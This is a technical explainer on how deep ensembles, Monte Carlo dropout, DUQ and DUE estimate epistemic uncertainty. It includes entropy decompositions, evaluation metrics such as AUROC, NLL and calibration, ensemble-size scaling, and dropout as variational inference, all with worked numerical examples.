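# Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, DUQ and DUE: how they estimate epistemic uncertainty and how to compare them fairly

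## What epistemic uncertainty is and how estimates of it are scored

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness in the data and remains however much data is collected. The distinction matters for neural networks because an image classifier outputs class probabilities even for images unlike any in its training data, and the probabilities alone do not show how much evidence supports them.

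Newer methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are usually compared with four methods published between 2016 and 2021. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout averages several predictions from one network, randomly switching off parts of it for each prediction. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre in feature space, the space of the network's internal representations. Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) puts an approximate Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) on top of a network that roughly preserves distances between inputs. How the four methods rank in a published comparison depends a good deal on how the experimenters scored and tuned them.

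### Two kinds of not knowing

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin for longer does not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can learn from a dictionary that it means head. A probability of one half describes both situations equally well, so the probability alone does not distinguish them.

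*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives the example of a hypothetical image classifier trained on 100 photos of dogs and one photo of a cat. It works acceptably on dogs, fails on many cats, and gives "cat" very low probabilities. If someone collects more cat photos and retrains it, the errors fall, so the uncertainty about cats was mostly epistemic. If a photo is so blurred that human annotators disagree about the animal, the uncertainty about it is aleatoric, because more photos of other cats will not settle what is in that one.

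The distinction between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty holds only while the input features, the classes and the model family stay fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when each example is described by one feature but separate completely when a second feature is added. Collecting more data with only the first feature would not remove the overlap. Epistemic uncertainty includes both doubt about whether the model family contains a good model and doubt about which model in the family is best. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that most methods neglect the first.

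### Splitting entropy into two parts

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ given an input $x$, it is

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit for an even split between two classes.

Now take $M$ networks, where network $m$ predicts $p_m$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of their predictions. Then

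$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average entropy is the mean of the individual networks' entropies. Fixing one network removes any doubt about which network is right, so whatever spread remains in its prediction counts as aleatoric. The difference $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which is how much we would expect to learn about which network is right by seeing the true label. In the full Bayesian version, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit to Depeweg and colleagues, the average is over a probability distribution on all possible network weights. A few networks or dropout passes approximate that distribution.

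A small calculation with two networks and two classes, made up for illustration, shows what the split does.

| Predictions of the two networks | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the top row, the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of mutual information, because each network is fairly confident in a different class. In the middle row, the total entropy is also 1 bit, but both networks predict (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information is zero.

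The bottom row shows that mutual information is zero when two networks agree, whether they are right or wrong. If both have learned the same error and agree that a photo of a shoe shows a cat, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is still zero. Mutual information measures disagreement among the networks used, so it is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if those networks differ where data are scarce.

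An ordinary single network has no other networks' predictions to compare with its own, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it as capturing aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. DUQ is also a single network, but it outputs a distance rather than a number of bits. Comparisons between DUQ and an ensemble therefore use only each method's ranking of the inputs from least to most uncertain.

### Why the data contain no right answer

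Test images come with labels for checking a classifier's predictions, but not with labels for its uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) provides a target for uncertainty estimates called the regret, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction on that input. For a Bayesian model with logarithmic loss (minus the log of the probability given to the true label), the mutual information equals the expected regret under the model's current posterior.

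Computing the actual regret for an input requires its true label probabilities. Suppose an image's true label probabilities are 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", and a network predicts 50% for each. Its expected log loss is 1 bit. The best possible prediction would still lose 0.72 bits on average, so the regret is 0.28 bits. But an ordinary dataset stores only one label for the image, say "cat", so a researcher sees a loss of 1 bit and can't tell how much of it a better model could have avoided.

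Repeated labelling gets around this for a few datasets. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and CIFAR-10H adds about fifty human labels to each of its 10,000 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treat the shares of the votes as the true probabilities and compute the regret against them. These shares are only estimates, and a share of 0.8 from fifty votes has a standard error of nearly 0.06. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, point out that such data directly capture only the aleatoric part and leave out whatever the annotators themselves were unsure of. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that epistemic uncertainty belongs to the model. The right answer therefore changes when the same network is retrained on the same data from another random start.

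### The substitute tests

Since most datasets rule out a direct check, researchers ask whether an uncertainty estimate is useful for something they can measure.

To test **out-of-distribution (OOD) detection**, the experimenter trains a model on one dataset, mixes that dataset's test images with images of another kind, and checks whether the unfamiliar ones get higher uncertainty. Researchers usually summarize the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.5, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,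 so doubling every score doesn't change it. Researchers also distinguish "near" OOD data, which resemble the training set, from "far" OOD data, which are much easier to detect.

The result depends heavily on which inputs count as familiar. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with MC dropout on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and used predictive entropy to detect clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC was 0.97, though some clothing images still got very low entropy. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) added deliberately ambiguous digits to the familiar MNIST data. The entropy of a single network's output then reached an AUROC of only about 0.84 for each of three models, because ambiguous digits and clothes both produced high entropy. The two experiments used different networks and methods, so the ambiguous digits may not explain the whole gap, but the decomposition does predict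 a lower score. Total entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and clean digits have too little aleatoric uncertainty to reveal the problem. An ensemble has the same problem if the experimenter scores it by predictive entropy instead of mutual information.

In **selective prediction**, the model may decline to answer on its most uncertain inputs, and the experimenter scores it on the rest. Plotting accuracy against the share of rejected inputs gives an accuracy-rejection curve, which should rise if the uncertainty estimate is informative and stays flat if the rejections are random. The curve is usually summarized by the area under it, but a more accurate model also gets a larger area, even if its uncertainty estimate is no better. Paplhám and colleagues therefore take the area under the error-based version of the curve and rescale it to be 0 for the best possible ordering and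 1 for a random one. Selective prediction normally uses total uncertainty, because an error counts the same whether ignorance or noise caused it.

**Active learning** starts with a few labelled inputs and adds labels for the ones the model is most uncertain about. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Hofman and colleagues start with 1,000 labelled images, add 1,000 in each of nine rounds, retrain each time, and average the accuracy over the rounds. A method can do well just by being a better classifier, so they also run each method with images chosen at random to separate this effect from the benefit of its uncertainty estimates.

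**Negative log-likelihood (NLL).** This is a penalty for giving low probability to what happened, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the true class costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. In regression, where the model predicts a number $y$ through a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, the Gaussian version for one data point is

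$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

When a prediction misses by 2, its NLL is 2.92 with $\sigma = 1$, 2.11 with $\sigma = 2$ and 2.43 with $\sigma = 4$, so NLL penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that only the true distribution attains the best score on average. However, NLL scores the whole prediction, so a method can lower it by predicting the mean or the noise more accurately without estimating epistemic uncertainty any better.

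**Calibration error.** A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Valdenegro-Toro observes that a model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence is constant. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every input has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to trust.

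A method can do better than others on one of these tests and worse on another, so a claim that it estimates epistemic uncertainty well should include the name of the test.

### Settings, data splits and baselines

All of these scores also depend on hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter chooses before training and ordinary training does not learn. For example, the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every step to discourage overfitting. The dropout rate is the share of the network's internal activations randomly set to zero during training. Each uncertainty method also has its own hyperparameters. Valdenegro-Toro gives typical dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.5 for MC dropout, and for DUQ a length scale (how quickly confidence falls with distance from a class centre) of 0.05 to 0.5. The scores also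 depend on the backbone, the network that turns an input into features, so a fair comparison gives all methods the same one or reports what happens when it changes.

To make these choices without biasing the final score, researchers divide their data into three parts: a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for comparing hyperparameters, and a test set for computing the final score, ideally once. If someone picks the dropout rate that does best on the test set, they are using it as a second validation set, and the reported score will overstate the method's performance. This separation is harder to maintain for OOD detection, because tuning for it requires some unfamiliar data, and a length scale that suits one unfamiliar dataset may suit the next one less well.

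A baseline is an existing, usually simpler method run under the same conditions as a new one, so that the difference in scores measures what the new method adds. The simplest baseline is a single ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues found that it was highly competitive on selective prediction with ImageNet, a large photo dataset, and that two methods built specifically to express uncertainty did consistently worse.

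But a baseline only does this job if it has been tuned. As an invented example, suppose two methods are equally good, and changing the hyperparameters of either scatters its AUROC around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A team that tries twenty settings for its own method, keeps the best, and runs the baseline once with default settings will on average report about 0.92 against 0.90. This procedure isn't dishonest, and the 0.92 may even hold up on fresh data, but the baseline would have reached it too with the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of settings tried or the same computation used to choose them. Readers can correct for this only when a paper reports each method's tuning budget. Hofman and colleagues list undocumented hyperparameter choices among the field's problems, along with testing rival methods on different tasks, datasets and metrics.

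## Deep ensembles and the choice of ensemble size

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over the weights and are harder to train. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but adds that their apparent lead over other methods narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

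### The recipe

The original procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. For classifiers the usual cross-entropy loss already qualifies, because it equals the NLL.
2. Give each of the $M$ networks its own random starting weights.
3. Train every network on the full training set, each with its own random ordering of the examples. The networks don't interact, so they can train in parallel.
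4. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each training input $x$ with label $y$, compute a slightly altered input $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y))$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights, and train on both. The alteration moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. The recommended $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range.
5. At prediction time, average the $M$ sets of class probabilities with equal weights.

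Adversarial training is meant to make predictions vary smoothly around each training point. In the original tests, it helped on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that adversarial training isn't strictly necessary, and later users mostly leave it out.

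### Means and variances in regression

For regression, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and training minimises the Gaussian NLL. The ensemble's prediction is then an equal mixture of $M$ Gaussians. For convenience, the original method replaces this mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2.$$

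Rearranging the variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose one network predicts a mean of 2 with variance 1, and another predicts a mean of 6 with variance 3. The ensemble's mean is 4. The average of the predicted variances is 2 and the variance of the two means is 4, so the total variance is 6, and two thirds of it is epistemic. The single Gaussian is a rough summary because it peaks at 4, where the mixture has a dip between the two networks' predictions.

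Some users leave out the predicted variances and report only the spread of the predicted means. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) does this with ten networks, so its uncertainty band has no aleatoric term. This omission matters when the data are noisy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that the spread of five networks trained on squared error estimated uncertainty less well than a variance learned by minimizing the NLL.

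### Why the members disagree

The training loss of a neural network has many low points, and networks with different starting weights end up in different ones. These networks fit the training examples about equally well but can make different predictions on other inputs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), citing experiments by Fort and colleagues, write in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that the starting weights are the main source of this diversity and the ordering of the data contributes less.

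Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured how much the networks disagreed on each input by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction. This sum equals $M$ times the mutual information. When they gave letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, the networks agreed most about "I", which looks like a 1.

An older way to make ensemble members differ is bootstrapping, also called bagging. Each member trains on $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the $N$ available, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The probability that a given example appears at least once is

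$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

for large $N$, so each network sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging is useful for models that would otherwise reach the same solution every time. Neural networks already reach different solutions, and they suffer from having less data. In the original tests bagging made the results worse, which is why every member gets the full dataset.

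A gentler version, the Bayesian bootstrap, keeps every example but gives each a random weight in the loss. This added variation doesn't make it better than a deep ensemble. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, show that if a network can separate the training classes perfectly, then under certain conditions on the network and its training, reweighting the examples doesn't change the solutions that training converges to. A suitably stabilised Bayesian bootstrap therefore produces the same kinds of networks as a deep ensemble, and they found little difference between the two in their experiments.

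### What the disagreement estimates

Frequentist statisticians ask how much a prediction would change if the model were trained on a different sample from the same population. A deep ensemble doesn't measure this directly, because all its members are trained on the same data. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) worked out what it measures instead.

They start from the Bayesian mutual information and show how it behaves when the number of training examples $N$ is large. For two classes, it is approximately

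$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\,p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of the first class and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The denominator means that the same error matters more when the outcome is nearly certain. An estimate that varies by 0.05 around a true probability of 0.95 contributes about five times as much mutual information as one that varies by 0.05 around 0.5.

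To estimate this quantity, they repeatedly reweight the training examples at random and retrain the model, then compute the mutual information across the resulting models. They prove that the estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. The estimate also splits into two parts. The resampling part measures how predictions change between reweighted datasets after averaging over random seeds, which fix the network's initial weights and the data order. The seeds part measures how predictions change between seeds on the same reweighted dataset. A deep ensemble computes the seeds part, using the original dataset instead of the reweighted ones.

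Jain and Bates compared the sizes of the two parts by training 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of 25, for a total of 650 networks per task. For ImageNet they used ten of each. The ratios below are slopes of best-fit lines across the test inputs.

| Dataset | Resampling part ÷ seeds part | Deep ensemble ÷ seeds part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with seeds part |
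|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The seeds part was larger in all four tasks, and the deep ensemble tracked it closely. The resampling part was substantial on ISIC, which has only 900 training images. On CIFAR-10 the ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.21 with only 5% of the data, and to 0.24 with the ordinary bootstrap instead of random weights.

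There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 epochs (passes through the data) and averaged 83% accuracy. The same basic architecture reached 94.1% in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DUQ. Networks that stop early may differ more from seed to seed than fully trained ones, which would inflate the seeds part. Second, the proof assumes that the data determine one best set of weights, which Jain and Bates acknowledge is doubtful for neural networks. If that were true and training always found those weights, every seed would give the same network and the seeds part would be zero. The dominance of the seeds part is therefore an experimental finding about real networks that the theorem does not explain.

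Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but disagreement between seeds does not always do so. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained ensembles of ten networks on increasing shares of CIFAR-10. The average mutual information, which measures this disagreement, rose from 0.232 with 1% of the data to 0.332 with 2%, then fell to 0.152 with 10% and 0.071 with all of it.

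### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian, and others have since debated this. A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over weights, multiplies it by the likelihood (how probable the training data are under each set of weights), and averages predictions over the resulting posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) summarises two earlier positions. Wilson and Izmailov argued that the posterior of a typical Bayesian network concentrates near the best-fitting weights, so ensemble members serve as approximate samples from it. Wild and colleagues concluded that an ensemble is not Bayesian unless its members train jointly, with an extra term in the loss that pushes them apart.

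Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use the training data to choose the prior, a procedure called empirical Bayes. They prove that if any prior is allowed, the priors that make the training data most probable put all their probability on the best-fitting networks. These networks all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. If every ensemble member is a best-fitting network, the ensemble is therefore both such a prior and its own posterior, and averaging the members is exact Bayesian averaging. This doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who assume a prior fixed in advance.

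The argument is valid but gives little assurance about the uncertainty estimate. Five copies of one best-fitting network also satisfy the theorem, but their mutual information is zero on every input. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't determine which of the possible priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong. Wu and Williamson make a similar criticism based on their bootstrap result, because in their framework a deep ensemble implicitly assumes that all future data will repeat the training examples, which is false for any realistic test set. Whether the ensemble counts as Bayesian therefore depends mainly on which priors one allows, and the amount of disagreement among its members still needs testing.

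### How many networks

The original deep ensembles paper recommends $M = 5$ networks. Training time, storage and prediction time all grow in proportion to $M$, except in variants such as BatchEnsemble whose members share weights, so the choice of $M$ depends on how much each extra network improves the results. Two early sets of results give a rough idea of this improvement. The NLL figures come from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' test on ImageNet. The AUROC figures come from van Amersfoort and colleagues, who trained on CIFAR-10 and used the entropy of the averaged prediction to detect SVHN images.

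| Networks | ImageNet NLL (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.933 ± 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.789 | 0.941 |
| 15 | not tested | 0.942 |

Both series flatten as the ensemble grows. Going from one network to three raised the AUROC by 0.020, while going from ten to fifteen raised it by 0.001. The gap between three and five networks is no larger than the reported spread, and the last two rows have no error bars. Ensemble size still affects the paper's comparison with DUQ, which scored 0.927 ± 0.013 on the same test, about level with three networks and below ten.

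For the NLL there is a theory of how the gains shrink. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, consider the probability that a randomly initialised and trained network gives to the true class of one image. If this probability has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across networks, the expected NLL of an ensemble of $M$ is approximately

$$-\log\mu + \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}.$$

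Log loss rises more when a probability is too low than it falls when the probability is too high by the same amount, so variation between networks raises the average loss. Averaging the predictions of $M$ independent networks divides their variance by $M$ and reduces this extra loss roughly in proportion. If the relationship were exact, an ensemble of $M$ networks would achieve $1 - 1/M$ of the improvement available from infinitely many, or 50% with two networks, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

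The ImageNet figures follow this pattern closely. The curve $0.770 + 0.189/M$, which is a rough check and comes from neither paper, passes through the values for one and ten networks. It gives 0.865 for two networks and 0.808 for five, close to the measured values of 0.867 and 0.809. On this curve, an ensemble of ten is within 0.02 of the limit of 0.770.

Lobacheva and colleagues tested the relationship with two families of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at many network sizes, tuning weight decay and dropout for each size. A curve of this kind fitted well from $M = 1$ upwards, with gains shrinking slightly more slowly than $1/M$. Using only six trained networks, they could also predict the NLL of large ensembles from that of ensembles of one to four, with errors one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the NLL itself. Wider networks gained less from ensembling. They suspected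 that these networks needed stronger regularisation, but did not rule out that wide networks are less diverse.

Other papers found different ensemble sizes to be sufficient. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no appreciable improvement beyond ten networks. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) studies ensembles that predict atomic energies and forces and whose members share most of their weights. It finds that 32 members were enough for stable uncertainty scores on all five of its datasets, although on one of them even 64 members occasionally gave miscalibrated results. Extra members take little extra compute when they share weights, so that number doesn't carry over to ensembles of separate networks.

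Ensemble size also changes the uncertainty estimate. Wimmer and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks on all of CIFAR-10 and found an average mutual information of 0.0706, about a fifth higher than the 0.0585 for ensembles of five drawn from it. The aleatoric part barely differed, at 0.0482 for ten networks and 0.0480 for five. They describe their results as quite robust to ensemble size. The rise is expected mathematically because averaging over more networks tends to spread out the combined prediction, while the average entropy of single networks stays the same. A rise of the same proportion on every input wouldn't affect the AUROC. But if an alarm threshold on the mutual information is set using five networks and ten are then deployed, the alarm will go off more often.

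### Settings copied from the single network

Deep ensembles add almost nothing to tune except $M$, but each member still has a learning rate, a weight decay and a number of epochs. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* describes the method as hyperparameter-free, which leaves out these settings. Researchers usually tune them on a single network and copy them to all members, which reduces the number of training runs. Trying twenty settings on one network and then training five final members takes 25 runs, while trying the same settings on whole ensembles of five takes 100.

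The best settings for one network need not be the best for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt explain this with a standard decomposition:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average loss of the members} - \text{ambiguity}.$$

For squared error, the ambiguity is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean. If the true value is 5, the two networks above that predict 2 and 6 have squared errors of 9 and 1, which average 5. The ensemble predicts 4, so its squared error is 1, and the ambiguity is the difference of 4. When we tune a single network, we look only at the average loss, so we reject settings that make each member slightly worse but the members' errors more different.

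Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared the best weight decay for a single network with the best for an ensemble of four or eight on four classification tasks (images, molecular graphs, tabular data and news text). The ensemble's best weight decay was the same on the news text and lower on the other three tasks. It fell from 0.00075 to 0.00056 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.000056 to 0.000018 on the tabular data. Tuning weight decay for the ensemble instead of a single network gave small gains. On CIFAR-10, the NLL improved from 0.129 to 0.127 and the calibration error from 0.009 to 0.006, but on the tabular data the calibration error got worse, from 0.001 to 0.004.

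The number of epochs made a more consistent difference. Early stopping ends training when the validation loss stops improving, and that loss can be each member's own or the whole ensemble's. Monitoring the ensemble's loss led to longer training and lowered the ensemble's NLL and classification error, although individual members generally had worse NLL and calibration. This adds little overhead when the members train in parallel, but all members must share a validation set.

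Calibration can also differ between the members and the ensemble. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on validation data, to make its probabilities more or less extreme. On CIFAR-10, applying it to each member separately improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Averaging the members' predictions already makes them less confident, so members that are well calibrated individually can produce an underconfident ensemble.

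All these experiments use the same settings for every member, although some ensembles vary the hyperparameters between members. The experiments suggest that copied settings usually make a deep ensemble only slightly worse, and that adjusting early stopping is the way to recover the difference with the least compute.

### When the members agree far from the data

A larger or better-tuned ensemble does not help if all its members make the same predictions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with the "two moons" dataset, in which each class forms one of two interlocking crescents. They trained networks with three layers of 20 units each on 1,000 points. The ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and confident everywhere else, including far from any training point. Its members had all divided the plane along nearly the same diagonal line.

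Far from the boundary, each individual network is also confident. These networks are piecewise linear, so the raw output that favours one class typically keeps growing as the input moves away. An output of 1 near the data gives that class a probability of 0.73. Ten times farther out, the output may be 10, which gives 0.99995. The ensemble would be uncertain there only if its members favoured different classes, and on two moons they don't. Scoring by mutual information instead of entropy wouldn't help, because mutual information also depends on disagreement between members.

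Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the ensemble's agreement in empty regions of two moons to the simplicity of the data, which leaves the networks little room to differ. The ensemble of five beat DUQ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where they suspect that more complex data let the members differ while still fitting the training set. Two moons is therefore weak evidence about how ensembles rank on photos, but it does show that different starting weights alone don't guarantee disagreement in empty regions.

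Weight decay can make this worse, because pulling every member's weights towards zero leaves fewer distinct solutions. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found a lower optimal weight decay for ensembles, which fits this explanation. But van Amersfoort and colleagues removed weight decay from their two-moons ensemble to encourage diversity, and the members still agreed.

If all members start from the same weights, the ensemble loses its main source of diversity, and only the order of the data and other randomness in training can make the members differ. Some methods save training time by collecting several members from a single training run, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that this also reduces diversity.

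According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models are often impractical because of the computation they require. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model also start with mostly the same weights, which may reduce disagreement between seeds. Jain and Bates's two tasks with pretrained networks, ISIC and AG News, had the highest ratios of resampling to seeds, 0.66 and 0.37, as expected if a shared start has this effect. But those datasets also differ from the photo datasets in size and kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

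## Monte Carlo dropout and the choice of dropout rate

A deep ensemble needs several training runs, while Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single trained network. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using the spread of these predictions to estimate the model's uncertainty. Many networks already used dropout against overfitting, so the method could estimate their uncertainty without retraining.

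### Random masks in training and at prediction time

Let $p$ be the dropout rate, the probability of dropping a unit. Some papers, including Gal and Ghahramani's, use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, but the formulas below use the dropping probability throughout. During training, dropout replaces each activation $h_j$ with

$$\tilde h_j = \frac{z_j}{1-p}\,h_j, \qquad z_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ 0 & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

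The zeros and ones form a mask, and every example gets a fresh mask at every training step. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average activation unchanged. In ordinary use, dropout is off at prediction time and all the units contribute. In MC dropout it stays on, and the same input goes through the network $T$ times with different masks. For regression, the prediction and its variance are

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\tau^{-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t - \bar y)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

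where $\tau$ is the noise precision, or one divided by the variance of the noise in the data. If four passes give 3, 5, 4 and 8, the mean is 5 and the epistemic variance is 3.5. With $\tau = 2$ the total variance is 4.

For classification, each pass produces class probabilities, and the entropy formulas for ensembles apply with passes in place of networks. Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image classifier on MNIST and tested it on twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated a little further than the last. It predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. Over 100 passes, the scores of the leading classes were well separated for the upright digit but overlapped for the middle images, where the probability of the predicted class varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

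### Dropout training as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani justify the method by showing that ordinary dropout training already fits an approximate Bayesian model. The exact posterior over a network's weights $\omega$ is too hard to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and makes $q$ as close to the posterior as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is equivalent to minimising

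$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels and $p(\omega)$ is the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data and the second penalises distance from the prior.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. Choose a $q$ that mimics dropout. Each layer's weight matrix is $W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$, where $M$ is an ordinary matrix and $z$ is a random mask. Training adjusts only $M$.
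2. Estimate the first term with one random mask per training example. The result is the usual dropout training loss.
3. Approximate the second term under a Gaussian prior. For each layer it becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\,l^2\,\lVert M\rVert^2$, plus a similar term for the biases. This has the same form as weight decay. The prior length scale $l$ expresses how slowly we expect the function to vary, and a larger $l$ pulls the weights harder towards zero.
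4. Divide everything by $\tau N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, and match the penalty to a weight decay of strength $\lambda$.

The match gives

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

For example, with 1,000 examples, $\lambda = 0.0001$, $l = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, the formula gives $\tau = 4.5$, a noise variance of 0.22. Doubling the amount of data without changing the weight decay would double the implied noise variance to 0.44, although the data are no noisier. To keep the noise level fixed, the experimenter has to halve the weight decay. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani instead computed the weight decay from $\tau$. They set $l$ to 0.01 for most datasets and searched for the $\tau$ that did best on validation data. For classification they set $\tau$ to 1.

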